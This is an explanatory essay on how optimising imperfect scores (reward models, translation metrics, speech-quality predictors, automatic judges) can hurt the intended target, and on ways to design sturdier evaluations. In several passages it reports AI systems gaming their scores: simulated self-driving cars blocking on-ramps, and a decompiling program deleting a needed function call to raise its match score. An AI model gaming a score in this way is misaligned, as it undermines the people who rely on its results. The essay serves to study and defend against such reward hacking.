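Shifting probability further into the tail requires even less KL divergence. Outputs that score above 10,000 occur once in a trillion and average 15,000. Raising their frequency to one in 10,000 also doubles the overall average score, but with a KL divergence of about 0.002. If the score were normally distributed, the same gain in standard deviations would require a KL divergence of at least 1.5.

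The average target can hardly change when nearly all outputs stay the same. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the target has a light tail, its average must approach the original model's average as the KL goes to zero. A KL limit can therefore allow a huge rise in the score with no improvement in the target. They prove that models with this outcome exist, but not that training would find them. They think that the score and the KL are both more likely to grow when the developer only subtracts a KL penalty from the score, and that the target may then improve.

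They prove similar results for cutoffs, assuming that the error is independent of the target. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the target's, the average target of the accepted outputs returns to the average for all outputs as the cutoff rises. If the error's tail is light enough and the target has no upper limit, the average target rises without limit. The second result also covers the loophole example, where the error never exceeds 10, so the target eventually rises without limit there too, but this doesn't help a developer who stops at 1,000 outputs.

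El-Mhamdi and Hoang define their weak and strong forms by the correlation between score and target among outputs above the cutoff. In the weak form, the correlation is near zero, and in the strong form it is negative. They also assume independent errors. The result depends on the shape of both distributions:

| Target | Error | Result as the cutoff rises |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Exponential | Average target levels off and the correlation is exactly 0 |
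| Normal | Normal | Correlation goes to 0 very slowly |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Power law | Average target rises, then falls back to where it started |
| Power law | Power law with a lighter tail | Correlation goes to 1 |
| Power law | Power law with a heavier tail | Correlation becomes negative |

The correlation can turn negative when errors follow a power law, because errors larger than x then exceed it by an average amount proportional to x. A poor output needs a larger error than a good one to reach the cutoff, so it tends to overshoot the cutoff by more. Among the accepted outputs, the highest scores therefore tend to belong to the worst ones.

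El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough estimate of how strict a cutoff can safely be when errors have heavy tails. With a correlation of 0.9 between score and target, keeping less than about half of the candidates can be counterproductive. Keeping only the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. But the estimate does not hold in general. In one of their examples with two power laws, the harm began only at about the top one in four million, whereas the estimate was near one in 256.

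Most scores in the eight cases do not meet the heavy-tail premise, because they have a maximum. BLEU cannot exceed 1, PESQ predicts a rating on a scale from 1 to 5, and many judges can only accept or reject. When a score is bounded, a KL divergence near zero keeps its average near the original value.

Reward models have no such maximum, so Kwa and colleagues examined two of them. The scores that one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave to 16,000 texts written by a Llama model looked approximately normal. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A language model that used the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 but gain only 0.026 points of reward. They did not search every possible sequence, so they could not rule out a heavy tail further out.

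### Errors that depend on quality

Reversals have nevertheless appeared in experiments with reward models. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors are not independent of the target, so the outputs with the largest errors are also bad in other ways. This is plausible, but a reversal alone does not prove it, because in the loophole example the errors are bounded and independent and the target still falls over a wide range of n.

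Dependence between the error and the target can prevent improvement even if errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. In an example from the same paper, the target has a standard normal distribution. Outputs within one standard deviation of the average have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other outputs have accurate scores. At a very high cutoff, mediocre outputs with errors large enough to pass are far more common than outputs good enough to pass on an accurate score. As the cutoff rises, nearly all accepted outputs are therefore mediocre, with an average target no higher than 1.

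El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case, in which the average target value falls without limit as the cutoff rises. At every level of quality, the errors average zero and have the same variance, so a simple check of bias and variance would not reveal the problem. But the errors have heavier tails for worse outputs, so the highest scores come from very bad ones. The construction also requires a target with no lower bound.

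Majka and El-Mhamdi allow dependence between the target and the error in two settings. If both are normal with average zero, the average target above a high cutoff m is approximately

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

Here a is the variance of the target, b is the variance of the error and c is their covariance. The covariance is positive if better outputs tend to have larger errors. With a = 1 and b = 0.5625, as in the normal example, the multiplier is 0.64 if target and error are independent, 0.60 if c is 0.3 and 0.73 if c is −0.3. As long as score and target are positively correlated, the multiplier is positive, so this kind of dependence changes the size of the shortfall but cannot cause a reversal.

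In their other setting, the target is never below zero and averages 1, and worse outputs tend to have larger errors. The average target among outputs above the cutoff goes to zero as the cutoff rises. For one choice of parameters, raising the cutoff tenfold makes this average about 100 times smaller. It falls faster when the overall distribution of errors has a lighter tail, which is the opposite of what happens with independent errors. Knowing how heavy the tail is therefore isn't enough to predict how much harm selection will do.

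Majka and El-Mhamdi define the forms of Goodhart's law by the average target as well as by the correlation. In the strong form, the average target goes to its minimum, and in the weak form, it stays below some level short of its maximum. These definitions do not exactly match shortfall and reversal. An average target that rises, peaks and returns to its original level is a reversal, but under their definitions it is only the weak form.

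Several of the cases are consistent with dependent errors. The metrics that rated Egyptian Arabic translations gave high scores to fluent text in the wrong variety of Arabic, and some judges accepted almost empty answers. In both cases, the largest errors were on outputs with almost none of the target quality. None of the experiments measured the full distribution of errors at each level of quality, so the theorems show what could have happened but not how large the effect should have been.

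### Qualities the score leaves out

A score can also measure something accurately and still miss something else people value. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a system that optimises some of the qualities people care about and ignores the rest. They assume that more of any quality is better for people, and that a shared limit on resources eventually forces a trade-off among all the qualities.

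One of their examples is a website that recommends content. People value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. The score includes only revenue and engagement. The next table uses illustrative values for a system that starts with high diversity and well-being:

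| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, optimisation improves the total because the system had too little revenue and engagement. Past the middle row, the total falls because the loss of diversity and well-being outweighs each further gain in revenue and engagement.

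Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation converges, every omitted quality ends at its lowest possible level. They also give conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large if an omitted quality can fall far enough. Roughly, the resource limit must prevent gains in some qualities from making up for unlimited losses in others.

The premise of a shared limit suits some cases better than others, so optimising a score doesn't necessarily reduce the qualities it omits. Each position in a protein holds only one amino acid, so a sequence chosen purely to raise AlphaFold2's confidence may leave no room for the amino acids that would help it dissolve. A computer program, by contrast, can usually pass its tests and be readable too. Maintainers rejected some working code because it was badly written, but passing the tests hadn't necessarily made it less readable.

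### Why some optimisation helps

Optimising an imperfect score also brought real improvements in most of the cases. BLEU rewards made language models more useful, filters raised the success rate of protein designs, and a combined reward seems to have improved speech. *Correlated Proxies*, by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), explains when such gains are certain.

They call a score a correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation, r, with the target on outputs from the system before optimisation. They say that reward hacking has occurred if optimising the score leaves the target lower than it was for the original system. The improvement in the target then has a minimum:

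target gain ≥ (score gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

The gains are in standard deviations. χ² is the chi-squared divergence, another measure of distance from the original system. It is the ratio of each output's new probability to its old one, averaged over the new system's outputs, minus 1. The square-root term is the most that the part of the score unrelated to the target can contribute.

For best-of-n selection without ties, χ² is n²/(2n − 1) − 1. For a normally distributed score and a correlation of 0.8, the next table compares the guaranteed gain with the gain when the target is also normally distributed.

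| n | Score gain | χ² | Guaranteed target gain | Gain if the target is normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.8 | 0.45 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.3 | 0.37 | 1.23 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 9.3 | 0.05 | 1.49 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 49.3 | none | 2.01 |

Up to n = 21, the highest-scoring output must be better than average on the target, however the errors are distributed. Beyond that, the target may still improve, but the correlation between score and target alone no longer guarantees it. With a cutoff, some gain is guaranteed when the system accepts the top 16% of outputs, but not when it accepts only the top 2.3%.

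Moderate selection works because it mostly picks outputs that were already fairly common, and the correlation describes common outputs well. The gains also shrink as the number of outputs grows. In the loophole example, going from 1 output to 10 raises the expected target by 1.5, while the chance of picking a loophole is only 1%. Going from 100 to 1,000 would add only 0.7 even without loopholes, and it raises the chance of picking one from 10% to 63%.

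Noisy human preferences can also support substantial gains. In Aouad and colleagues' mathematical model, picking the answer that wins the most comparisons achieves a gain within a factor of about 1.4 of the best possible when there is a lot of data.

Chi-squared divergence also penalises shifts towards rare outputs more heavily than KL does. In the two versions of the heavy-tail example, doubling the average score gave a KL of only 0.08 and 0.002. The chi-squared divergences were about 100 and 10,000 respectively, so a limit on chi-squared divergence would rule out both.

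Laidlaw and colleagues tested such limits in five settings. In a traffic simulation, the score was the average speed of all vehicles, and the goal was to keep total commuting time short. Without a limit, the self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramps, so motorway traffic flowed freely while other drivers waited indefinitely. In another setting, a program gave insulin to simulated diabetes patients, and its score put too much weight on cost. In the table, higher numbers are better.

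| Setting | Original system | Optimised without a limit | Best result with a chi-squared limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.68 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Language model answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes in a simple grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

Optimising the scores without a limit led to a reversal in every setting, while optimising them with a suitable limit produced improvements. The choice of what to limit also mattered. In the insulin setting, limiting how far the patients' glucose levels and doses moved from the original pattern worked better than keeping each dose close to the original system's, which was not enough because small changes in dose added up to very different glucose levels.

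The table shows the best limit strength for each setting, which the researchers found by measuring the target. A developer who cannot measure the target would have to estimate the correlation. A small meta-evaluation may miss rare loopholes and so overestimate the correlation, which would make the guarantee too optimistic.

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) are more pessimistic about general-purpose AI. They argue that strong optimisation plausibly harms the intended goal by default, because the conditions for better outcomes are narrow. They also argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, so developers need a principled limit on optimisation.

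The eight cases only partly support this argument. Reversals were common when a single score was strongly optimised, but several systems improved under heavy optimisation, and most of the cutoffs caused only shortfalls. The cases also involve much narrower tasks than those the paper addresses. The paper's claim about the breaking point has better support. OpenAI's researchers correctly predicted the general shape of one curve for up to 60,000 answers, but they had to measure the target to find where it peaked.

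## Designing scores, cutoffs and evaluations that hold up

Developers can rarely predict how far a score can be optimised before it becomes unreliable. But they can test it on the kind of outputs it will judge, look for loopholes before training on the score, and measure the target itself where selection is strongest.

### Testing a score on the systems it will compare

A few unusual systems can account for most of a score's correlation with human ratings. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, reanalysed the 2019 WMT competition for translation metrics. They looked for systems with human ratings far from the rest by calculating

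z = (rating − median rating) / (1.483 × median distance from the median rating)

and removed any system with a z above 2.5 or below −2.5. They used medians because an extreme system shifts the mean and inflates the standard deviation, which can hide it. The table gives correlations with human ratings before and after the removal. YiSi-1 compares embeddings of the translation and a human reference, while YiSi-2 compares the translation with the source text.

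| Metric | English–German, all | Without outliers | English–Kazakh, all | Without outliers | Gujarati–English, all | Without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 | 0.34 | 0.69 | −0.57 | 0.82 |

Range restriction alone would lower some of these correlations. But in German, YiSi-1 kept a correlation of 0.92 on the same 20 remaining systems, while that of YiSi-2 fell to zero. YiSi-2 had correctly given one terrible system a low score, but its scores provided no information about the others. In Gujarati, most metrics had wrongly given the outlier a high score, so removing it raised their correlations and hid a real error. It is therefore best to report the correlations both with and without outliers.

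Correlations among only the top few translation systems are unstable. For German to English, BLEU's correlation with human ratings was 1 among the systems ranked second to fifth, but −1 among the top four. Mathur and colleagues found similar swings in small groups of weaker systems, so a low correlation at the top doesn't prove that a metric is worse at judging good translations.

WMT now compares systems in pairs. In soft pairwise accuracy, the agreement between a metric and the human judges on one pair is

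1 − |p from human ratings − p from metric scores|

where p is the p-value of a test of whether the first system is better than the second. Suppose p is 0.40 from the ratings and 0.55 from the metric. The two lean in opposite directions, but neither shows a clear difference, so the agreement is 0.85. If p is 0.01 from one and 0.99 from the other, they confidently contradict each other and the agreement is 0.02. A metric's result is its average over all pairs.

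Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, included two deliberately uninformed metrics as a check. One predicts quality from the source text alone, so it cannot tell systems apart. It got 0.51. The other uses only the translation and got 0.57. An older version of CometKiwi, which uses both the source and the translation, got 0.53, compared with 0.79 for the simple overlap score chrF and 0.85 for GPT-4.1 as a judge. Without the uninformed metrics, a reader might have taken 0.53 for weak but real agreement.

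The choice of translation systems also affects a metric's evaluation result. When Lavie and colleagues kept only systems that were unlikely to have been tuned on metrics, the result for a 2022 version of COMET rose from 0.71 to 0.77, while the results for chrF and GPT-4.1 changed by less than 0.01. A developer who plans to use COMET on tuned systems should rely on the 0.71 result.

### How large a difference in scores needs to be

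Even a good metric can produce differences too small to matter. Papers often reported BLEU improvements of 1 to 2 points, but Mathur and colleagues found that people saw a real improvement in only about half of such cases. For each metric, Lavie and colleagues estimated how large a score gap between two systems gives an 80% chance that human ratings also differ significantly. They compared this with the gap that gives an 80% chance that the difference in metric scores is statistically significant.

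| Metric | Gap for a significant difference in the metric | Gap for a significant difference in human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.87 | 3.0 |
| chrF | 0.66 | 2.8 |
| COMET (2022) | 0.0041 | 0.017 |
| CometKiwi (2022) | 0.0046 | 0.048 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 1.5 | 6.1 |

The values in the first column are smaller because they concern only whether the metric would give a similar result on other passages. A metric that consistently scores the worse system higher can pass that test. The second column pools 14 language pairs, so the right gap for any one pair may differ.

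Top systems often have scores closer together than this. In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026), the average scores of nine systems on a larger version of CometKiwi were all within 0.056 of each other. General language models can also get the same scores when experts rate them differently. *EuroExec* (2026) tested models on 32 questions about business decisions, with expert-written answers. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 all had a ROUGE of 0.41 and a BLEU of 3.5, but their average ratings from experts ranged from 3.30 to 3.78.

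### Attacking a score before relying on it

A score can agree with people on ordinary outputs and still be easy for a system to exploit, so developers can try to exploit it themselves first. In October 2026, Alavi and Williamson proposed a standard way to do this for scores that predict how listeners rate speech.

A neural codec compresses each recording into a list of numbers and turns the numbers back into sound. An attacking network learns, by reinforcement learning, to raise the predicted rating by making changes of a fixed size to these numbers. The attack succeeds if the rating rises by more than 0.3 points and at least one of four other measures, such as intelligibility, gets worse by more than a set margin.

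Alavi and Williamson compare the altered recording with an unaltered copy that has also passed through the codec, rather than with the original as earlier tests did, because the codec can change the rating by itself. For one predictor that they had tried to protect, this correction lowered the attackers' apparent success rate from 31% to 8%. They also train several attackers, because the results depend heavily on chance. Five attackers that differed only in their random starting point succeeded on between 0% and 38% of recordings against the same predictor.

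With five attackers for each predictor and 500 test recordings, the success rates were:

| Predictor | Average attacker | Best attacker |
|---|---|---|
| NISQA | 89.6% | 91.6% |
| SSL-MOS | 20.5% | 25.2% |
| DNSMOS | 13.6% | 20.0% |
| UTMOS | 5.7% | 7.6% |

These figures compare the predictors under one fairly mild kind of attack. A different attack that used SSL-MOS's gradients to alter the waveform directly succeeded on nearly every recording. UTMOS's low rate doesn't prove it is safe, because Ochiai and colleagues raised UTMOS scores by similar means without improving the speech. Alavi and Williamson ran no listening test, so a successful attack may not always make the speech sound worse.

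They then tried to repair SSL-MOS by training it to rate the successful attacks below the unaltered copies, and repeated the attack and repair three times. The success rate of newly trained attackers fell from 23% to 5% and then 2%, but rose to 14% after the third round. In two of the three runs, the predictor ended up slightly easier to exploit than at the start, so the hypothesis about patching failed under the test they had specified in advance. Training on random changes to the codec's numbers, without an attacker, reduced the rate to 2%.

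The repairs did not work on a second codec, where attacks succeeded more often than before. They also lowered the predictor's average correlation with human ratings on 12 other datasets from 0.73 to 0.64. A version trained against several kinds of attack resisted attacks with the second codec, but its correlation fell to 0.55.

Repairing the predictor may still make it a somewhat safer reward. A speech enhancement network trained on the original predictor lost 0.23 points of PESQ, while one trained on the predictor after three repairs lost 0.03. But SI-SDR fell by about 6 decibels for both networks, and the preregistered comparison, which counted how many measures got worse, found no difference.

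People can also look for weaknesses. For its translation metrics competition, WMT (2026) invited "breakers" to write examples that metrics would score wrongly, then had every competing metric score them. This can reveal errors that ordinary translations rarely contain, but an attack or set of examples covers only the loopholes its designers can reach or imagine.

### Held-out scores and ensembles

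A held-out score can reveal a loophole in the training score only if it doesn't have the same loophole. When Alavi and Williamson trained a speech network on the unprotected SSL-MOS, PESQ and SI-SDR fell, but NISQA and UTMOS rose. A developer using NISQA and UTMOS as held-out scores would have concluded that the speech had improved. PESQ and SI-SDR were better checks here because they compare the output with the clean recording instead of predicting a rating from the output alone.

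Another defence is to optimise several scores together, though the results with combined speech rewards were mixed. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this for language models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They trained five reward models that differed only in their random starting points, and used a larger reward model as the target. They optimised either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the models. Both methods lower the score of an answer that only some of the models overrate.

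With best-of-n selection, this almost eliminated the fall in the target and improved performance by up to 70%, even when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, it reduced the fall, and combining it with a small KL penalty prevented the fall.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles of reward models did better than single models, and worked best when their members had been pretrained separately. But some errors could still be exploited because every member shared them. In one task, for example, all the reward models favoured answers formatted as lists.

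The benefit of averaging is easy to calculate if the scores are equally accurate. Let v be the variance of each score's error, and r the correlation between the errors of any two scores. The average of k scores then has an error variance of

v × (r + (1 − r) / k)

In the earlier example, where the score has a correlation of 0.8 with the target, the error variance v is 0.5625 times the target's variance. Averaging five such scores with independent errors raises the correlation to 0.95. If the correlation r between their errors is 0.5, averaging five scores raises it only to 0.86, and adding more cannot raise it above 0.88, because averaging does not reduce the error the scores share.

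Translation metrics often make the same errors. Mathur and colleagues compared the decisions of five metrics on 1,362 pairs of systems. More than half of each metric's wrong decisions were also made by all four others, even though the five included metrics based on word counts, embeddings and a trained network.

Taking the lowest score in an ensemble can work better than averaging when a loophole affects only one member. If the loophole adds 10 points to one of five scores, the average rises by 2, but the lowest score is still no higher than any of the other four. If it adds 10 points to all five, the lowest score also rises by 10. A varied ensemble therefore protects better than a large one, and developers still need some measure of the target to find errors that all the members share.

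### Rating the outputs that selection picks

Human ratings reveal more about drift when people rate the outputs that the score selects instead of a random sample. In the earlier example, where one output in 1,000 has a loophole, people who rate 100 random outputs will probably not see it. If they instead rate the highest-scoring output from each of ten batches of 1,000, the chance of missing it is less than 1 in 20,000.

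The same reasoning applies to competitions, where the comparisons that matter most are usually among the best systems. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) proposes choosing which system to rate next as the ratings come in. After people have rated a few outputs from every system, a program repeatedly chooses a system at random, with a probability proportional to 1 divided by its current rank, so higher-ranked systems are more likely to be chosen.

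With ten systems and 1,000 ratings, equal allocation gives each system 100. If the systems are ranked correctly from the start, this rule gives about 341 to the first, 171 to the second and 34 to the tenth. The margin of error on the gap between the top two is then about a third smaller than under equal allocation, if their ratings are independent and equally variable. The paper proves that the rule is optimal under similar assumptions if the importance of ranking two systems correctly is proportional to 1 divided by the squares of their ranks. In simulations based on translation competitions, the rule ranked the top systems more accurately than equal allocation did.

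The method can be unfair if the hardest passages come first, because a system with few ratings would be judged mostly on those. To correct for this, the program can estimate

rating = quality of the system + easiness of the passage + noise

and use it to fill in the missing ratings. Another problem is the optimiser's curse, since the winner probably ranks first partly through lucky ratings. Fresh ratings of the winner give a fairer estimate of its quality.

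Ratings can also be collected faster. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professional translators rated English-to-Japanese translations either one at a time or several side by side. Showing three at once cut the average time per passage from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds and the average disagreement between raters from 20 to 17 points out of 100. A translation received slightly lower ratings beside a stronger one, so the order and grouping should be random. WMT used this method in 2026, when it moved to having people judge nearly all systems. That still takes a lot of work, as the resulting data contain 102,060 rated items, according to Kanojia and colleagues.

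### Correcting a score with a few human ratings

If people can rate only some outputs, developers can use a cheap score on the rest and the human ratings to correct it. This is called prediction-powered inference. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, apply it to comparisons between two translation systems. They estimate the gap in human ratings as

λ × average metric gap on unrated passages + average of (human gap − λ × metric gap) on rated passages

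where λ sets how much weight the metric gets. Suppose people rate 100 passages and prefer system A by 2 points on average. The metric favours A by 6 points on those passages, but by only 5 on 10,000 others. With λ at 1, the estimate is 5 + (2 − 6), or 1 point. The metric exaggerates A's lead, but it also shows that the rated passages happened to suit A better than most. With λ at 0.5, the correction is half as large and the estimate is 1.5.

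For any fixed λ, the estimate is right on average even if the metric is biased, because the same bias appears in both parts of the formula and cancels out. The best λ depends on how closely the human gap and the metric gap vary together from passage to passage. If unrated passages far outnumber rated ones, the share of human ratings saved is about r², where r is the correlation between the two gaps. The saving is 9% at a correlation of 0.3, 25% at 0.5 and 49% at 0.7. A negative correlation also helps, because λ can be negative.

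This makes the method unusually safe for systems tuned on a metric. If tuning inflates the metric without improving the translations, the correlation falls and the metric saves less work, but the estimate remains right on average. The ratings must come from the version being evaluated, because ratings of an earlier version cannot correct for a loophole the system has since learned to exploit.

The rated passages must also represent the rest. In the 2025 competition, people rated only the half of the passages on which the systems' translations differed most. This made the ratings more informative for ranking systems, but the ratings cannot simply be combined with metric scores on the other half. The method also estimates an average, so it doesn't identify which individual translations are bad.

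### Cutoffs with a stated error rate

Conformal calibration uses labelled examples to set a cutoff with a known error rate, without assuming that scores follow any particular distribution. For example, a developer who wants at most 5% of wrong answers to pass can collect 99 wrong answers, sort them by score, and accept only new answers that score above the fifth-highest.

If a new wrong answer from the same source is no different in kind from the other 99, it is equally likely to take any place in the combined ranking of 100. It passes only if it is among the top five, so its chance of passing is 5%. In general, with n wrong answers and the cutoff at the kth highest score, the chance is at most k / (n + 1). This limit holds even for a useless score, but the cutoff would then reject most good answers too.

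The 5% is an average over the sets of 99 answers the developer might have collected. An unlucky set can make the cutoff too low, and the chance of collecting one that pushes the true rate above 8% is about 9%. A larger set reduces this risk.

The guarantee also covers only the share of wrong answers that pass. The share of accepted answers that are wrong depends on how common right answers are too, and can be far above 5% if they are rare.

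Optimising for the score after calibration breaks the guarantee because the new answers are no longer like the labelled ones. If a model makes 20 independent wrong attempts at a question, each with a 5% chance of passing, and submits the highest-scoring one, the chance that it passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. To restore the 5% rate, the developer can collect 99 questions on which all 20 attempts were wrong and set a new cutoff using the highest score from each. That cutoff would be too low for 100 attempts. Training the model on the score changes its answers in less predictable ways, so the developer needs new labelled answers from the trained model.

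A cutoff looks more accurate than it is when it is tested on the same examples used to choose it. Lavie and colleagues tried to detect translations that people had rated below 10 out of 100, using the cutoff for each metric that worked best on the translations being tested. They measured success with F1, which is high only if most flagged translations are bad and most bad translations are flagged. Bad translations were so common for Egyptian Arabic that the metric based on the source text alone scored 76%, compared with 84% for the best metrics and 98% for a second human rater.

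### Separate cutoffs for reusing answers

One cutoff for every case can be too strict for some and too loose for others. A semantic cache stores a language model's answers and reuses one when a new prompt is similar enough to an old one, which saves time and money. Suppose it has stored the answers to "What is the capital of Austria?" and "How do I boil an egg?" A prompt asking for the capital of Australia may score as very similar to the Austria question but needs a different answer. A loose paraphrase of the egg question may score much lower, even though the stored answer could be reused.

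In *vCache* (2025), Schroeder, Desai and colleagues give each stored prompt its own rule for when to reuse its answer. When reuse is uncertain, the program gets a new answer from the language model and checks whether it matches the stored one. It uses these checks to estimate how the chance of a match rises with similarity for that prompt.

The user sets the highest acceptable error rate, δ. If the program's cautious estimate of the chance of a match is m, it must ask the model again with a probability of at least

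1 − δ / (1 − m)

If δ is 2% and m is 90%, the program must ask again 80% of the time. It reuses the stored answer the other 20% of the time, and a tenth of those answers are wrong, so the overall error rate is 2%. Once m reaches 98%, it can always reuse the answer. Schroeder and colleagues report that vCache kept to the chosen error rates in their experiments and reused more answers than caches with a single cutoff.

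The error rate covers all requests, including those the model answers afresh, so the rate among reused answers can be higher, as it is in this example. The guarantee also assumes that new requests resemble past ones and that the estimated curve has the right shape. Someone who deliberately words prompts to trigger the wrong stored answer would violate the first assumption. Because the program learns about each stored prompt separately, it saves little on prompts that few people repeat.

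### Graded scores beside pass rates

A pass rate can stay near zero while a system steadily improves, then rise suddenly. If an answer is ten tokens long and a model gets each token right independently with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰:

| Tokens right | Whole answers right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |
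| 99% | 90.4% |

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) used this argument in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* to explain "emergent abilities", which seem to appear suddenly once language models reach a certain size. Over 92% of the reported cases in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under one of two strict scores. One required an exact match with the reference answer, and the other gave credit on multiple-choice questions only if the model gave the right option the highest probability.

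When they then rescored GPT-3 models' answers to arithmetic problems by how many tokens would have to change to make them correct, the sudden jump became a gradual improvement. Using larger test sets, they also found that the smaller models, which had seemed to fail completely, did better than chance. They produced apparent jumps in image networks by choosing a strict enough score.

Jason Wei, who led an influential 2022 paper on emergent abilities, replied in the essay *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (2023) that people often care about exact correctness. If the answer to a sum is off by one digit, it is still wrong. This is a good reason to keep the pass rate, but it doesn't contradict the finding that a graded score can reveal progress earlier.

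Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) raised a stronger objection in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They plotted test results against how well models predicted text instead of model size. On some tests, performance stayed at chance until prediction error fell below a certain level, even with graded scores. Strict scoring therefore explains many of the jumps, but probably not all.

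Graded scores can also mislead, because a system can gain partial credit without getting closer to a useful result. The program that rebuilt Nintendo 64 code sometimes raised its match percentage by deleting a necessary function call. Reporting a pass/fail result alongside the graded score makes such cases easier to notice. WMT (2026) reports both for metrics that mark errors in translations, and calculates them automatically from the marks. The graded score starts at 100 and loses 10 points for each major error and 2.5 for each minor one. A translation passes only if it has no marked errors.

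Suppose every translation from a system has two minor errors, and a new version removes one error from each. The average score rises from 95 to 97.5, but the pass rate stays at zero. If the new version instead corrects both errors in half of the translations and leaves the rest unchanged, the average is also 97.5, but half of the translations are ready to publish.

A pass rate from an automatic judge also needs to come with the judge's false-accept and false-rejection rates, because the two errors have different consequences. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) compared two sets of instructions for a language model that judged whether customer-service agents had completed their tasks. Overall agreement with the true outcomes did not differ significantly, but the false-accept rate was 17.3% with the first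 set and 11.5% with the second. That gap came from only three cases, so it is weak evidence that the second set is better.
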